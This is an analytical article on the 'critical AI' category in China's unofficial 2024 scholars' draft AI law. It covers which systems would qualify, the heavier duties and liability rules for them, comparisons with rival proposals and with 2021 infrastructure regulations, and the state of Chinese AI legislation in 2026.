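# The "critical AI" tier in the 2024 scholars' draft of a Chinese AI law

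## The scholars' draft and its place in Chinese lawmaking

Critical AI (关键人工智能) is a category proposed in an unofficial scholars' draft of a Chinese AI law from March 2024. It would cover AI used in critical infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, foundation models above a certain size, and anything that later laws add. The companies behind these systems would have heavier duties and face stricter liability than other AI companies. The draft has no legal force, but people study it because China has no national AI law and its government has published no draft of one. Scholars' proposals are therefore some of the most detailed public evidence of what such a law could contain.

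### The draft and its drafters

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has 96 articles in nine chapters. Its Chinese subtitle, 学者建议稿, means a draft proposed by scholars, so the usual English translation, "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", is a little misleading because it suggests a draft awaiting their comments. East China University of Political Science and Law published it on 16 March 2024 through the WeChat account of its Digital Rule of Law Institute, a few days after the European Parliament voted for the EU's AI Act. The English translation, dated 2 May 2024, is from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

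The scholars' draft lists seven drafters, the first of whom is Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law. Five more are university academics: Yang Jianjun (Northwest University of Political Science and Law), Zhao Jingwu (Beihang University), Han Xuzhi (East China University of Political Science and Law), Zheng Zhifeng (Southwest University of Political Science and Law) and Xu Xiaoben (Zhongnan University of Economics and Law). The other drafter, Cheng Ying, is a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research academy.

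The state-run newspaper Global Times described Zhang as one of the draft's leading scholars and one of only two Chinese experts on the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI. It also reported that all the drafters had taken part in legislative work before, and that scholars normally produce two or three proposed versions before an important Chinese law passes. That practice shows little about how much of any one version survives into the law. Zhang told the paper that the draft provides directions for future legislation, but as one of its drafters she was expressing a hope for her own work.

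| Chapter | Articles | Subject | Main provisions on critical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–13 | General provisions | – |
| 2 | 14–31 | Development and promotion | – |
| 3 | 32–40 | Users' rights and interests | – |
| 4 | 41–57 | Obligations of developers and providers | 50–57: scope and duties |
| 5 | 58–68 | Supervision and management | 61–62: grading of AI, special supervision |
| 6 | 69–77 | Special application scenarios | – |
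| 7 | 78–81 | International cooperation | – |
| 8 | 82–93 | Legal liability | 85: liability for harm |
| 9 | 94–96 | Supplementary provisions | – |

Chapter 4 has two parts. Articles 41 to 49 apply to AI in general and would require developers and providers, for instance, to assess risks before launch and report major incidents. Articles 50 to 57 define critical AI and add further duties, so critical AI would be subject to both sets of rules.

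Later in the draft, Article 58 briefly mentions critical AI, giving a national coordinating mechanism the job of working out rules on its security. Article 61 calls for a system that grades AI by its economic and social importance and by the harm it could do, with special regulation for critical AI. Article 62 lists what the supervisors would do. Under Article 85, a provider of critical AI would have to pay for harm the system causes unless the provider could prove it was not at fault. Article 96 leaves the date of entry into force blank.

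### Who and what the draft covers

The drafters sort those they want to regulate into three roles. Under Article 94, developers are the individuals and organisations that develop AI products and services, providers are those that provide them, and users are those that use them. These definitions are nearly circular, and they don't prevent one company from holding more than one role. If one firm trains a model that reads X-rays, a second sells it as a service, and a hospital uses it, then on a natural reading they are the developer, the provider and the user. The patient has none of these roles, but under Article 35, people whose interests may be significantly affected by AI would have the right to ask the provider for an explanation and to reject a decision made by AI alone.

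Two months later, six of the seven drafters explained their thinking in *人工智能法* ("AI Law"), a set of short essays by Yang Jianjun (杨建军), Zhang Linghan and colleagues (2024) in Beihang University's social science journal. Han argues there that a Chinese law should cover AI along the whole chain from source to end user, whereas EU law focuses on the moment a system enters the market or goes into service. He would count someone as a developer only if their work leads to a product or service for others. If pure science also counted as development, he says, a great many university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality rules.

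A *foundation model* is a large model, trained on broad data, on which other people can build many applications. The drafters do not define the term, but they use it in this sense in Article 90, on liability, which distinguishes the foundation model from the "derived" AI that others make with it.

*General AI* (通用人工智能) is separate from critical AI, though readers can easily confuse the two. A system could be either one without being the other. Article 94 defines general AI as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that can be applied in multiple fields, and Article 77 gives its developers some duties of their own. The Chinese term can also mean "artificial general intelligence". The translators preferred "general AI" because the definition refers to broad capabilities, not human-like cognition, but their heading for Article 77 uses "AGI".

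*Critical information infrastructure* is an existing category in Chinese cybersecurity law, which the drafters borrow, again without defining it. It means networks and systems, such as those of power, transport or finance, whose failure would seriously harm national security or the public. The Chinese word for "critical", 关键, is the same as in "critical AI", which Global Times translates as "key AI".

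*Main oversight departments* is the draft's collective name for the government bodies that would enforce the law. Article 59 divides enforcement among the departments of the State Council, China's cabinet, each within its own field, and local departments from the county level upwards, instead of creating a single AI regulator. China already supervises AI in a similar way. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a mid-2026 guide, the Cyberspace Administration of China takes the lead, while the ministries for industry and public security, the market regulator, and the health and financial authorities handle AI in their own areas. Critical AI in a hospital would therefore probably fall under a different department from critical AI in a bank.

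The most troublesome term is 安全, which can mean "safety" or "security". The translators chose between the two case by case, so Article 7 is about "safety" in English and Article 41 is about "security", although the Chinese word is the same. The "security risk assessment" in Article 42 is broader than a cybersecurity check, since it also has to cover bias and discrimination, effects on individual rights, and whether an ethics review took place.

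Yang Jianjun's essay in the Beihang journal shows how broadly the word 安全 ("security") can be used. He cites a 2023 Chinese white paper on AI standards that puts two groups of properties under the term. The first is ordinary cybersecurity: confidentiality, integrity, availability and resistance to attack. The second includes reliability, transparency, explainability, fairness and privacy. He adds that countries understand the concept differently. An English reader who takes "security" in the draft to mean only national security or cybersecurity will read several of the critical AI duties too narrowly.

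### What Zhang wants from an AI law

The draft's lead author, Zhang Linghan (张凌寒, 2024), argues in the law journal article *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI law does China need?") that the law's goal should be to promote development, although much of the draft concerns duties and penalties. She wants a human-centred law that suits China's conditions and stage of development, and that legislators improve step by step. She recommends the "general principles" style (总则式), named after the general provisions that open a Chinese statute. A law in this style states common rules and leaves much of the detail to later instruments.

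Zhang explains more of her reasoning in her contribution to Yang and colleagues. She describes China as a "leading pursuer" in AI, ahead of most countries but still catching up. She quotes a line from a *People's Daily* report on Premier Li Qiang's 2023 meeting with German business leaders: "不发展是最大的不安全", or roughly, failing to develop is the greatest insecurity (不安全, the negative of 安全). If that is right, a law that slows the industry also weakens security. Zhang concludes that the law should lighten providers' duties, leave some room for error, and contain a chapter on promotion. The draft's chapter on promotion has 18 articles, more than any other chapter.

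The critical AI tier is part of the same plan. Zhang says that if the heavy duties fall on a limited class of systems, the developers and providers of ordinary AI can have fewer obligations. Cheng similarly argues in her essay that uniform rules for all AI would discourage innovation and could slow China's attempt to catch up, so the law should identify the areas that need close supervision and loosen control elsewhere.

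Zhang does not estimate how much relief the draft would bring, and the amount depends on what one compares the draft with. The relief is obvious compared with a law that put the critical AI duties on every system. But ordinary AI would still fall under Articles 41 to 49, whose duties are not trivial. A small company with a harmless product would have to assess its risks before launch and keep the report for at least three years.

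The preference for general rules also has a drawback, since it leaves some thresholds undefined. Cheng says provisions should be "coarse rather than fine" and should guide later laws for particular sectors, such as self-driving cars and medicine. Zheng favors deliberately leaving blanks (留白) where experts do not yet agree, arguing that no code has ever captured everything its society needed. Both positions are sensible for a technology that changes this fast. They also explain why Article 50 covers foundation models that reach "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and use without giving numbers, and why Article 61 leaves the oversight departments to set the grading standards and keep adjusting them.

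Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who helped write a competing proposal, objects in the same set of essays that unclear grading standards upset companies' business expectations and raise their compliance costs. This seems a serious problem for Zhang's approach in particular, because a company that cannot tell whether its model is critical AI may have to prepare as if it were, and the tier would then do little to reduce its burden.

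### National legislation in 2026

When the scholars published their draft, an official bill looked fairly close. Chinese laws of this kind usually begin as bills that the State Council, China's cabinet, submits to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body. Zheng's essay quotes the State Council's work plan of June 2023, under which the council was preparing to submit a draft AI law to the Standing Committee. No such draft has appeared publicly since.

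The official wording of 2026 is looser on some points and more urgent on others. Xinhua's *Minister* (2026) reported that the justice minister, He Rong, promised in March to speed up research on AI legislation. Two annual plans followed on 11 May, and Legal Daily (法治日报) quotes both in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*. The State Council's plan calls for accelerating "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI. Under the Standing Committee's plan, the relevant bodies are to proceed with research and drafting, with deliberation "视情" (as circumstances warrant). Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the newspaper that this amounts to a place on the list for preparatory review, which is not a commitment to debate a bill within the year.

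On 31 July Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning body, said that the legislative process for an AI law would speed up, according to TMTPost (钛媒体), in *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the commission's department for innovation and high technology, said the government would review China's experience in governing AI and move forward with "basic, comprehensive" legislation. She also said that work would speed up on separate laws for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Caixin (财新网) reported her remarks the next day in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) and noted that China still had no unified national statute on AI.

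These statements share a direction but include no date, so it is hard to tell from them whether a bill is near. Zhi told Legal Daily that China's path is to legislate field by field first and write a unified law once conditions are ripe, which for him depends on how well lawmakers understand the technology, its uses in industry, and the rules already in force. Lawmakers could declare those conditions met next year or wait for them indefinitely. In the same interview, Dai Xin of Peking University wanted legislators to concentrate on a top-level framework that settles who decides what and by which procedures, which is close to Zhang's statute of general rules.

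In the meantime, companies are subject to what Legal 500 describes as general statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information, plus specific measures on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI, content labels, ethics review and, since July 2026, AI companions. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added Article 20, which commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethical governance, risk prevention and supervision, but sets no detailed obligations for companies.

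The scholars' draft is not part of any of this. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in an online catalogue of AI laws and policies, lists it as a proposal that has not been enacted. Other academics have continued to write rival drafts, most recently a group at Zhejiang University. Yang Feng (杨峰, 2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, reported that the group released its second version on 7 November 2026. No later version of the draft by Zhang's group has been found, nor has a published official draft or any official text that adopts the term "critical AI".

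## Which systems would count as critical AI

Article 50 of the scholars' draft lists four types of critical AI, and a system would need to fit only one of them:

- AI applied to critical information infrastructure
- AI with a significant impact on personal rights and interests, such as life, freedom and dignity
- foundation models that have reached a certain level of compute, parameters and scale of use
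- other cases that laws or administrative regulations specify

Each type has a different test. AI in infrastructure qualifies because of where an operator uses it, AI that affects life, freedom and dignity qualifies because of its effect on people, and foundation models qualify because of their size and reach. A small, simple program could therefore be critical AI, and so could an enormous model that people use mostly for entertainment.

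### What each type would cover

The infrastructure type is probably the easiest to apply, since cybersecurity law already determines which networks count. But it could be very broad, because Zhang and colleagues require only that someone applies the AI to the infrastructure. The AI need not control anything or endanger anyone if it fails. Read literally, the condition covers both software that balances load on a power grid and a tool that summarises maintenance notes on the same network. A sensible regulator would exclude the summarising tool, but Article 50 gives it no grounds to do so.

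The type that concerns people has a different difficulty, which is clearer in Chinese. Zhang Linghan's summary in Yang and colleagues uses the phrase 人身权益, meaning rights and interests attached to the person, which Chinese civil law usually contrasts with property rights. An AI that misreads a cancer scan plainly affects these rights and interests, but one that wrongly refuses someone a loan may not, even if the refusal ruins the applicant. The drafters also leave open what makes an impact "significant", including whether a severe effect on a few people counts for more than a mild effect on millions.

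The foundation-model type lacks numbers, and it is also unclear whether a model would have to be large on all three measures or only on one. Two of the measures are compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into a model, and parameters, which are the internal values that training adjusts. The English translation joins the three with "and", which could mean either. Zhang's Chinese summary doesn't settle this, because it replaces all three with a single phrase, 达到一定能力级别 ("reaching a certain level of capability").

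If a model had to pass all three thresholds to count as critical AI, a developer could train a huge model and avoid the label by keeping it in-house, because its scale of use would stay low. If one threshold were enough, a modest model inside a very popular app would qualify. Regulators could also weigh the three together, which seems the most practical reading but also the hardest for a company to predict.

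Article 50 would allow only national laws and administrative regulations to add new types of critical AI. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, rank these as the top two of four tiers of Chinese legal instruments, followed by departmental and local regulations, then normative documents. They place the Cyberspace Administration's rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI in the departmental tier, so the agency could not add a type of critical AI by issuing similar rules.

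### How the authorities would decide

Government departments would still have a lot of influence through the grading standards in Article 61. These weigh a system's economic and social importance as well as its possible harm, so an AI that schedules containers at a major port might rank high because so much trade depends on it, even if it never hurt anyone.

It is unclear how these grades relate to Article 50. Article 61 mentions special regulation for critical AI in the same sentence as the grading system, but does not define critical AI as the top grade. If it is the top grade, economic importance could help make a system critical; otherwise, only the types listed in Article 50 count. Perhaps the drafters expected the grading standards to supply the numbers missing from Article 50. Article 58 suggests this, since it has one coordinating mechanism work out rules on both critical AI security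 and grading.

A system would become critical AI through an official determination. Article 62 would require the state to organise the identification of critical AI and announce the results, and Article 53 would require a provider that receives a notice of determination to register. The draft sets no time limit for identifying a system and gives companies no procedure for requesting or contesting a determination.

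Wang and colleagues read the draft law as imposing the other duties on a company only after designation. There is a good case for this reading. A company cannot measure its model against an unpublished threshold, and it would be harsh to fine the company for guessing wrong. Official identification would also be less useful if every company had to classify itself anyway.

The text doesn't quite support them, though. Only Article 53, on registration, mentions a notice. The other duties apply to "developers and providers of critical AI", and Article 50 defines critical AI without reference to any determination. Article 51 would also require companies to plan, build and start using their security measures at the same time as the AI itself, which would hardly be possible if the duty began only once the system was running.

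The timing of the notice would also matter to victims. Someone injured by a system before the notice arrived would want the court to treat the system as critical AI, because the provider would then have to prove that it was not at fault. The court might have to decide for itself whether the system fell under Article 50. Article 53 also assumes that the notice goes to the provider, which is a problem for a developer that is not the provider.

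The text is best read as requiring registration only after the notice, while the other obligations apply from the start. That would be reasonable for a grid controller, which obviously qualifies. It would be unfair to the developer of a foundation model near an unpublished threshold, so an actual statute would need to settle the point.

### General AI is a separate category

Article 77 would require developers of general AI to make it safe and trustworthy through "value alignment" (making a system's behaviour fit human values) and other technical means. They would also have to assess its safety regularly, report the results, and make it more transparent and explainable.

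Article 77 has no size threshold and no procedure for determining which systems it covers, and it applies only to developers. Many current language models would meet the draft's broad definition of general AI, including small ones far below any likely threshold for critical AI. A grid controller is critical but not general. A very large chatbot model would probably be both, and its developer would then have to follow both sets of rules.

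When Wang and colleagues compare liability rules, they use "general AI" in a different sense, to mean AI that is not critical. Their remarks on its liability are therefore not about Article 77.

### Exclusions and open-source AI

Article 95 would exclude from the law a person's use of AI for personal or family affairs, scientific research on AI, and "free and open-source AI". Military AI would come under separate rules set by the Central Military Commission. Since these exclusions apply to the whole law, a system that fits Article 50 could still be exempt from every critical AI duty.

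The open-source exclusion is the most important of these. "Free" here means free of charge. Both Zhang and Han write 免费开源 ("free of charge and open source") in their essays, so a model with public code and a licence fee would not qualify. Han mainly argues that people who publish an open model cannot effectively control what others do with it. He adds that extra duties would damage the open-source community, on which the AI industry partly depends.

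Article 90 is hard to reconcile with this exclusion. It covers cases where someone builds on a foundation model and uses the result to break the law. The developer, provider or user of the derived AI would be liable. The provider of the foundation model would share that liability if it knew, or should have known, about the illegal activity and failed to act, except where the model is open source. But this exception would be unnecessary for free open-source models if the law did not apply to them.

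Article 90 may be meant for open-source models that cost money. These would remain subject to the law, including the critical AI duties, and would escape only the joint liability. Han's essay suggests another explanation. He wants to exclude the act of providing a model free and open source, rather than the model itself, so a company that turned a free model into a paid medical product would still have to follow the law. That result is sensible and fits Article 90, but Article 95 excludes "free and open-source AI" without limiting the exclusion to the people who release it.

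Han's argument about control is a good reason not to hold publishers liable for what strangers do with their models, which is the subject of Article 90, but a weaker reason to exempt them from duties they could easily carry out before release, such as a risk assessment. Giving a model away does not reduce its compute or its number of parameters, and it may well increase its scale of use.

### Five test cases

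| System | Relevant type | Critical AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Power-grid controller | Infrastructure | Yes |
| Hospital triage tool | Effect on people | Almost certainly |
| Hiring filter | Effect on people | Unclear |
| Paid chatbot with hundreds of millions of users | Foundation model | Probably, through the model behind it |
| Large model released free with open weights | Foundation model | Probably not, because of Article 95 |

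The grid controller qualifies however small it is, and even if it never processes data about a single person.

A triage tool helps decide which patients doctors see first, so its mistakes can be fatal. The tool would not be exempt just because a nurse makes the final decision, since Article 50 has no exception for systems that only advise. Under Article 72, medical AI could serve only as a reference, so such an exception would leave hardly any medical AI in the critical tier, which cannot be what the drafters intended.

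The hiring filter is the hardest of the five to classify, and two regulators could reasonably reach opposite conclusions. Losing the chance of a job is mainly an economic harm, not a loss of life or freedom. But a filter that rejects people for their sex or ethnicity offends their dignity, and the words "such as" in Article 50 leave room for other personal interests. Article 37, on workers' rights, is little help. It would stop employers from punishing or dismissing people on the basis of AI alone, but it does not mention recruitment.

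The chatbot's scale of use is hardly in doubt, even though the draft sets no number. But Article 50 covers foundation models, and a chatbot is a product built on one. A company that trained its own model would probably be subject to the critical AI duties. A company that rents a model from another firm could have just as many users without providing a foundation model, and the draft does not settle whether those users count towards the scale of the other firm's model.

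Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its parameters so that anyone can run it, often without the training data or code. The drafters do not define "open source", so a strict regulator could decide that weights alone are not enough for the exclusion. Many developers also sell access to the same model on their own servers. Because that service is not free, it could be critical AI while the downloadable copy is exempt from the law.

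### Why the drafters combined these tests

The mixture of tests in Article 50 looks deliberate. Cheng argues in Yang and colleagues that a Chinese law should set its scope by considering where people use a system, what it can do and how many users it has. Those factors match the Article 50 types fairly well. She cites two foreign precedents. Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, and the American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required disclosure only for models more capable than GPT-4. Like Zhang, she wants to keep the burden off lower-risk companies.

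Cheng also wants lighter duties for small and medium-sized companies, such as simpler filing, but Article 50 makes no allowance for them. Because its test is based on effects, a startup with five employees and one triage tool would be in the same class as a large hospital software company. Patients would presumably want this, but the tier's relief therefore goes to companies with harmless products, not to small companies as such.

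### A list of activities that need permits

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a different solution in its model law, which first appeared in August 2023. Under the second version, which project leader Zhou Hui explains in Yang and colleagues, the authorities would draw up a "negative list", and anyone who wanted to develop or provide AI on the list would need a permit first. Providers of other AI would only have to file with the authorities, once they had a certain number of users, and companies that only develop such AI would not have to file. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, kept this combination of permits and filing in June 2025.

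A company can look itself up on a list, which is how Zhou Hui hopes to avoid the unclear grading standards he objects to. But this advantage depends on what is on the list, and the model law does not settle that. In Webster and Jason Zhou's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the first version, Mingli Shi warned that a long, broad or vague list could hold back the technology just as much. Zhou Hui's "certain number of users" is also as indefinite as the "certain level" in Article 50.

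A mistake would have more serious consequences under the model law, because launching a listed system without a permit would be illegal. Under the scholars' draft, a company could normally launch first and receive a notice later, unless another law required a licence. The model law is also more cautious about open source. Qiheng Chen complained in Webster and Zhou that its first version made no special provision for open source. According to Zhou Hui, the second version allowed people who provided free and open-source AI to have their liability reduced or removed under certain conditions. Article 95 of the scholars' draft would exclude them from the law outright.

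Wang and colleagues offer one of the few detailed comparisons of the two drafts. They describe the model law as centralised and precautionary, and the scholars' draft as flexible and favourable to innovation. All five are listed among the creators of the model law's third version, so they are judging a rival to their own draft, though if anything they are generous to it. However, their summary of critical AI omits foundation models, which makes the tier look more like a list of risky uses than it is.

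### Matching the system to the task

In 2026 a group at Zhejiang University proposed something more elaborate. According to Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026), in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布*, the first version of its draft grades AI on three scales:

| Scale | Levels | Examples of what assessors would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to act (能) | Auxiliary processing, limited automation, high automation, autonomous execution | Autonomy, access to tools, power to change digital or physical surroundings |
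| Cognitive maturity (智) | Basic, ordinary, fairly high, highly controlled | Accuracy, recognition of unusual inputs, explainability, conditions for human takeover |
| Task impact (事) | Low, ordinary, high | Interests at stake, severity of harm, number of people, whether the result is reversible |

Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital rule of law, thinks the risk comes from a mismatch between the three. His example is a system that can act continuously but cannot reliably tell when something is abnormal, used for a job that people's physical safety depends on. He told Red Star News that checking whether such a system belongs to a fixed category is not enough to decide whether it should do the job. He would also rather move a weak system to easier work than scrap it.

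In a June 2026 essay, *中国人工智能立法* ("AI legislation in China"), Sun Xiaoxia (孫笑俠, 2026) criticises the EU's AI Act for focusing on the task and giving too little weight to the match between ability and cognition. He expects such a law to overregulate immature systems and underregulate highly autonomous ones. Much of this criticism also applies to Article 50 of the scholars' draft. Its infrastructure and personal-rights types depend on the task and its effects, and its foundation-model type uses size as a rough proxy for ability. None of them depends on how reliable a system's judgement is, so a triage tool would be critical AI whether it was excellent or terrible.

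That seems right, but it is a weaker objection to the tier than it sounds. Classing a triage tool as critical means only that its makers owe extra duties, including regular risk assessments. It does not certify the tool as fit for use, and a terrible tool ought to fail the assessment.

Sun's scheme would also be difficult to run. Its three scales have four, four and three levels, which give 48 combinations, and his group wants a new judgement for each version, use and setting. Sun acknowledges that the group still has to work out how to test cognitive maturity and how large a gap counts as a mismatch. He also writes in his essay that nobody can observe a machine's understanding directly, so for legal purposes it has to be inferred from what the machine can do. The scales for ability and cognition may therefore partly measure the same thing.

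A category or a list is better for deciding who owes heavy duties, because a company needs to know the answer before it invests. Sun's matching test would be more useful in the assessment that follows. His group seems to accept some of this, since its draft also lists tasks that are presumed to have high impact, including any that involve life and health, dignity, equal opportunity, major property, education or employment. Under that list, the hiring filter that Article 50 leaves in doubt would be doing a high-impact task from the start.

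## What developers and providers of critical AI would have to do

The table compares the heavier duties in Articles 51 to 57 with what the scholars' draft would require of all AI. Article numbers are in brackets.

| Subject | All AI | Critical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures | Protective measures, regular checks, logs (41) | Also plan, build and use them together with the AI (51) |
| Procurement | – | Priority to secure and trustworthy equipment and services (51) |
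| Training data | Measures to improve quality (45) | Also labelling rules and audits (51) |
| Organisation | – | Security management body and a named person in charge (52) |
| Registration | Only where other rules require it (53) | Within 7 working days of the notice (53) |
| Risk assessment | Before launch and after significant changes (42) | Also at least once a year, with a report to the authority (54) |
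| Risks and human supervision | Explain risks, set up supervision and audits (9) | Also disclose new risks to users and help them supervise (55) |
| Incidents | Respond at once, report major ones (43) | Also keep an emergency plan and report all security incidents (56) |
| Company changes | – | Report mergers, divisions and dissolution (57) |

### What the heavier duties add

Under Article 51, a critical AI company could not train a model first and think about protecting it just before launch.

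The procurement rule is the only one in Articles 51 to 57 that also applies to users. A hospital using a critical triage tool, for example, would have to favour "secure and trustworthy" equipment and services. The draft does not define the phrase. Developers of large models spend heavily on computing hardware, so the rule could be expensive for them if officials decided that only Chinese chips were trustworthy.

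Data labelling means adding to data the answers a system should learn, such as marking which scans show a tumour. Developers of critical AI would have to write rules for this work, follow the oversight departments' requirements and audit the results.

Under Article 52, a company would have to report the name of the person in charge of AI protection to the authorities and publish that person's contact details. The article sets no minimum size for a company's "specialized security management institution". A large company probably has a security department already, but in a startup with five employees and one triage tool, the institution might be a single person.

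Providers would have to register but would not need advance approval, which Wang and colleagues regard as one of the draft's main advantages for innovation. Once a provider has registered, the authority would have 30 working days to record the filing or ask for more documents. The provider could apparently keep operating during that time, but Article 53 does not specify what would happen if the authority missed its deadline or found the documents inadequate.

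The yearly risk assessment may add little for a critical AI company that updates its model every few months, because every AI company would have to repeat its assessment after a significant change. No company would need an independent assessor. But a critical AI company would have to fix the problems it found and report to its oversight department, whereas an ordinary company could just keep the results on file.

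A company could probably satisfy Article 9 by having its own staff supervise the system, but for critical AI, Article 55 would also require it to give users the means to supervise the system effectively. A triage tool, for example, might show the nurse which symptoms produced a ranking and let her override it.

The rule on incidents could be the most burdensome, because Article 56 drops the word "major". The draft does not define "security incident". A failure in a power-grid controller is easy to recognise as one, but it is much less clear whether one dangerous answer from a chatbot counts, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will give many such answers.

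### The state's own tasks

Article 62 would give the state five tasks:

- identify critical AI and announce the results
- issue a product catalogue for the procurement of critical AI
- assess critical AI regularly against national standards, or commission outside organisations to certify it
- inspect and test systems at random, propose improvements and order outside audits when necessary
- organise regular emergency drills for providers

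These checks partly make up for letting companies assess themselves. The random inspections add to the authorities' powers, since Article 65 allows on-site inspections of AI activities only where the authorities suspect a violation. Their value would depend on whether the inspectors had the skill and computing power to test a large model properly.

The procurement catalogue is harder to interpret. It could list approved critical AI systems for hospitals and power companies to buy, or approved equipment for the companies that make critical AI. Either version would give officials considerable influence over the market. Article 62 does not specify whether buyers could choose products outside the catalogue.

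### The same fines for both classes

Zhang and colleagues propose no separate scale of fines for critical AI. Under Article 82, the authorities would first warn any violator, confiscate its illegal income and order it to correct the problem. A company that refused to comply could be fined up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000 at the 2024 exchange rate), and the managers responsible would each have to pay between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan.

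In serious cases the maximum fine rises to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The authorities could also suspend the business, fine managers up to 1 million yuan each and bar them from senior posts for a time.

A critical AI provider that skipped its yearly assessment would face the same maximum penalty as a small app company that skipped its pre-launch assessment. The authorities could still penalize the critical AI provider more harshly, because Article 83 would require them to consider the severity of the offence and the company's size. Under Article 93, they could reduce or waive penalties for any company that had an effective compliance system, cooperated and corrected the problem.

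Confiscation might cost a provider more than the fine. If a paid service failed to register, a strict authority might treat all its subscription revenue since the deadline as illegal income.

### Liability when someone is hurt

The two classes differ more in private lawsuits. Under Article 85, a provider of ordinary AI would be liable for harm if it had failed to meet its obligations under the law. A provider of critical AI would be liable unless it could prove that it was not at fault.

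Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital with nausea and back pain. An AI triage tool gives her low priority and the nurse follows its advice. She waits three hours, and a heart attack does lasting damage. She later learns that the developer trained the tool mostly on men's records, and she sues the provider.

If the tool were ordinary AI, she would normally have to prove that the provider had broken a duty. She might argue that it never did the bias check that Article 42 requires. But the provider has the records, and if they show a proper check, she could well lose. Her best remaining argument would rest on Article 46, which requires providers to ensure that their products' functions are safe. A court that read this broadly might treat the mistake itself as a breach, and the two liability rules would then differ much less than they appear to.

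Because the tool is almost certainly critical AI, the provider would instead have to prove that it had taken proper care. It could present test results for female patients, its yearly assessments and its warnings to hospitals. If it had never tested the tool on women, it would probably lose. The rule would matter most if nobody could explain why the tool ranked her so low, since that uncertainty would count against the provider.

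She would still have to prove that the tool caused the damage. The provider could argue that her heart was already failing when she arrived, or that the nurse should have noticed, since medical AI may serve only as a reference. The law article *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024) ("Updating the law on AI product liability") proposes two rules that Article 85 lacks. One is a presumption of causation to help people in her position, and the other would have courts distinguish AI that assists people from AI that replaces them.

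Someone harmed by an AI system might have an easier route than relying on the presumption in Article 85. Article 88 preserves claims for defective products, and Chinese product liability does not depend on fault. The presumption is therefore most useful where the AI is a service rather than a product, as a chatbot probably is.

A Hangzhou case illustrates the limits of the presumption. In June 2025, according to 浙江法治报 (2026), a legal newspaper in Zhejiang, a chatbot gave a user named Liang false information about a university campus, then promised to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan. The court held that an AI cannot make a legally binding promise, either for itself or for the company. The company argued that it had taken due care and that Liang had suffered no actual loss. If the chatbot had been critical AI under the scholars' draft, the company would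 have had to prove its due care, but Liang would still have had to prove a loss.

Article 85 places the presumption only on providers, although Wang and colleagues describe it as applying to developers. A developer that was not also the provider would be liable under Article 86 if it failed to meet its own obligations.

### A model in cybersecurity law

Most of the critical AI duties closely resemble those that China's State Council set in 2021 regulations for operators of critical information infrastructure. The table compares the draft with the English text in DigiChina's *Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations* (2021).

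| Scholars' draft | 2021 regulations | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 51: security measures | 12 | Nearly identical |
| 51: procurement | 19 | Close, but the regulations add a national security review |
| 51: data labelling | – | New |
| 52: security body | 14 | Close, but the regulations add background checks |
| 53: registration | – | New |
| 54: yearly assessment | 17 | Nearly identical |
| 55: risk disclosure, supervision by users | – | New |
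| 56: emergency plans, incident reports | 15, 18 | Similar |
| 57: mergers and dissolution | 21 | Nearly identical |
| 62: identification, inspections, drills | 10, 25–27 | Similar, but the catalogue is new |

These regulations were almost certainly the drafters' model, though their essays in the Beihang journal do not say so. The regulations require operators to plan, build and use security measures in step with the infrastructure (同步规划、同步建设、同步使用). Yang Jianjun's contribution to Yang and colleagues uses the same three phrases about critical AI. Zhang's 2024 article also recommends that an AI law draw on China's experience with internet legislation.

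The scholars' draft borrows duties from the 2021 regulations but places them on a different kind of company. The 2021 regulations bind the operator of the infrastructure, such as a power company. Under the draft, a power company that buys an AI grid controller is only a user, so most of the critical AI duties fall on the software company that supplied it. The supplier would have to assess the controller every year, perhaps without access to the network where it runs. Article 56 would also let the supplier interrupt the system's operation in an emergency without having to consult the power company first.

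Another difference is that Article 62 of the scholars' draft would have the state announce which AI is critical, whereas the 2021 regulations require the authorities to notify the operator and the public security ministry, but not to publish the results. Duan, Cai and Wang (2021), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, suggest in *《关键信息基础设施安全保护条例》速读* ("A quick read of the regulations") that the reason for not requiring publication may be confidentiality. Public announcements would be useful for patients and chatbot users, but one about a grid controller could show attackers which software to study.

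The presumption of fault and the highest fines do not come from the 2021 regulations, which leave compensation to general civil law. Under those regulations, an operator that skips its yearly assessment, for example, can be fined up to 1 million yuan if it refuses to correct the failure or if harm follows.

### Do these duties suit a foundation model?

Some infrastructure duties also suit critical AI. Developers need to protect their models from theft and sabotage, and a security team, an emergency plan and early attention to security would all help. Background checks on key security staff, an infrastructure duty that the drafters left out, seem particularly suitable. They could make it harder for an insider to steal a model's parameters, which, unlike a power station, can be copied.

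Infrastructure rules mainly aim to keep a system running and attackers out, but a foundation model can do serious harm while running perfectly, for example by helping a customer write malicious software. Emergency shutdowns are also more complicated for a model. Article 56 requires a company to resume operation promptly once it has removed the risk. That is reasonable for a broken server, but a developer may never be sure that it has removed a dangerous ability from a model.

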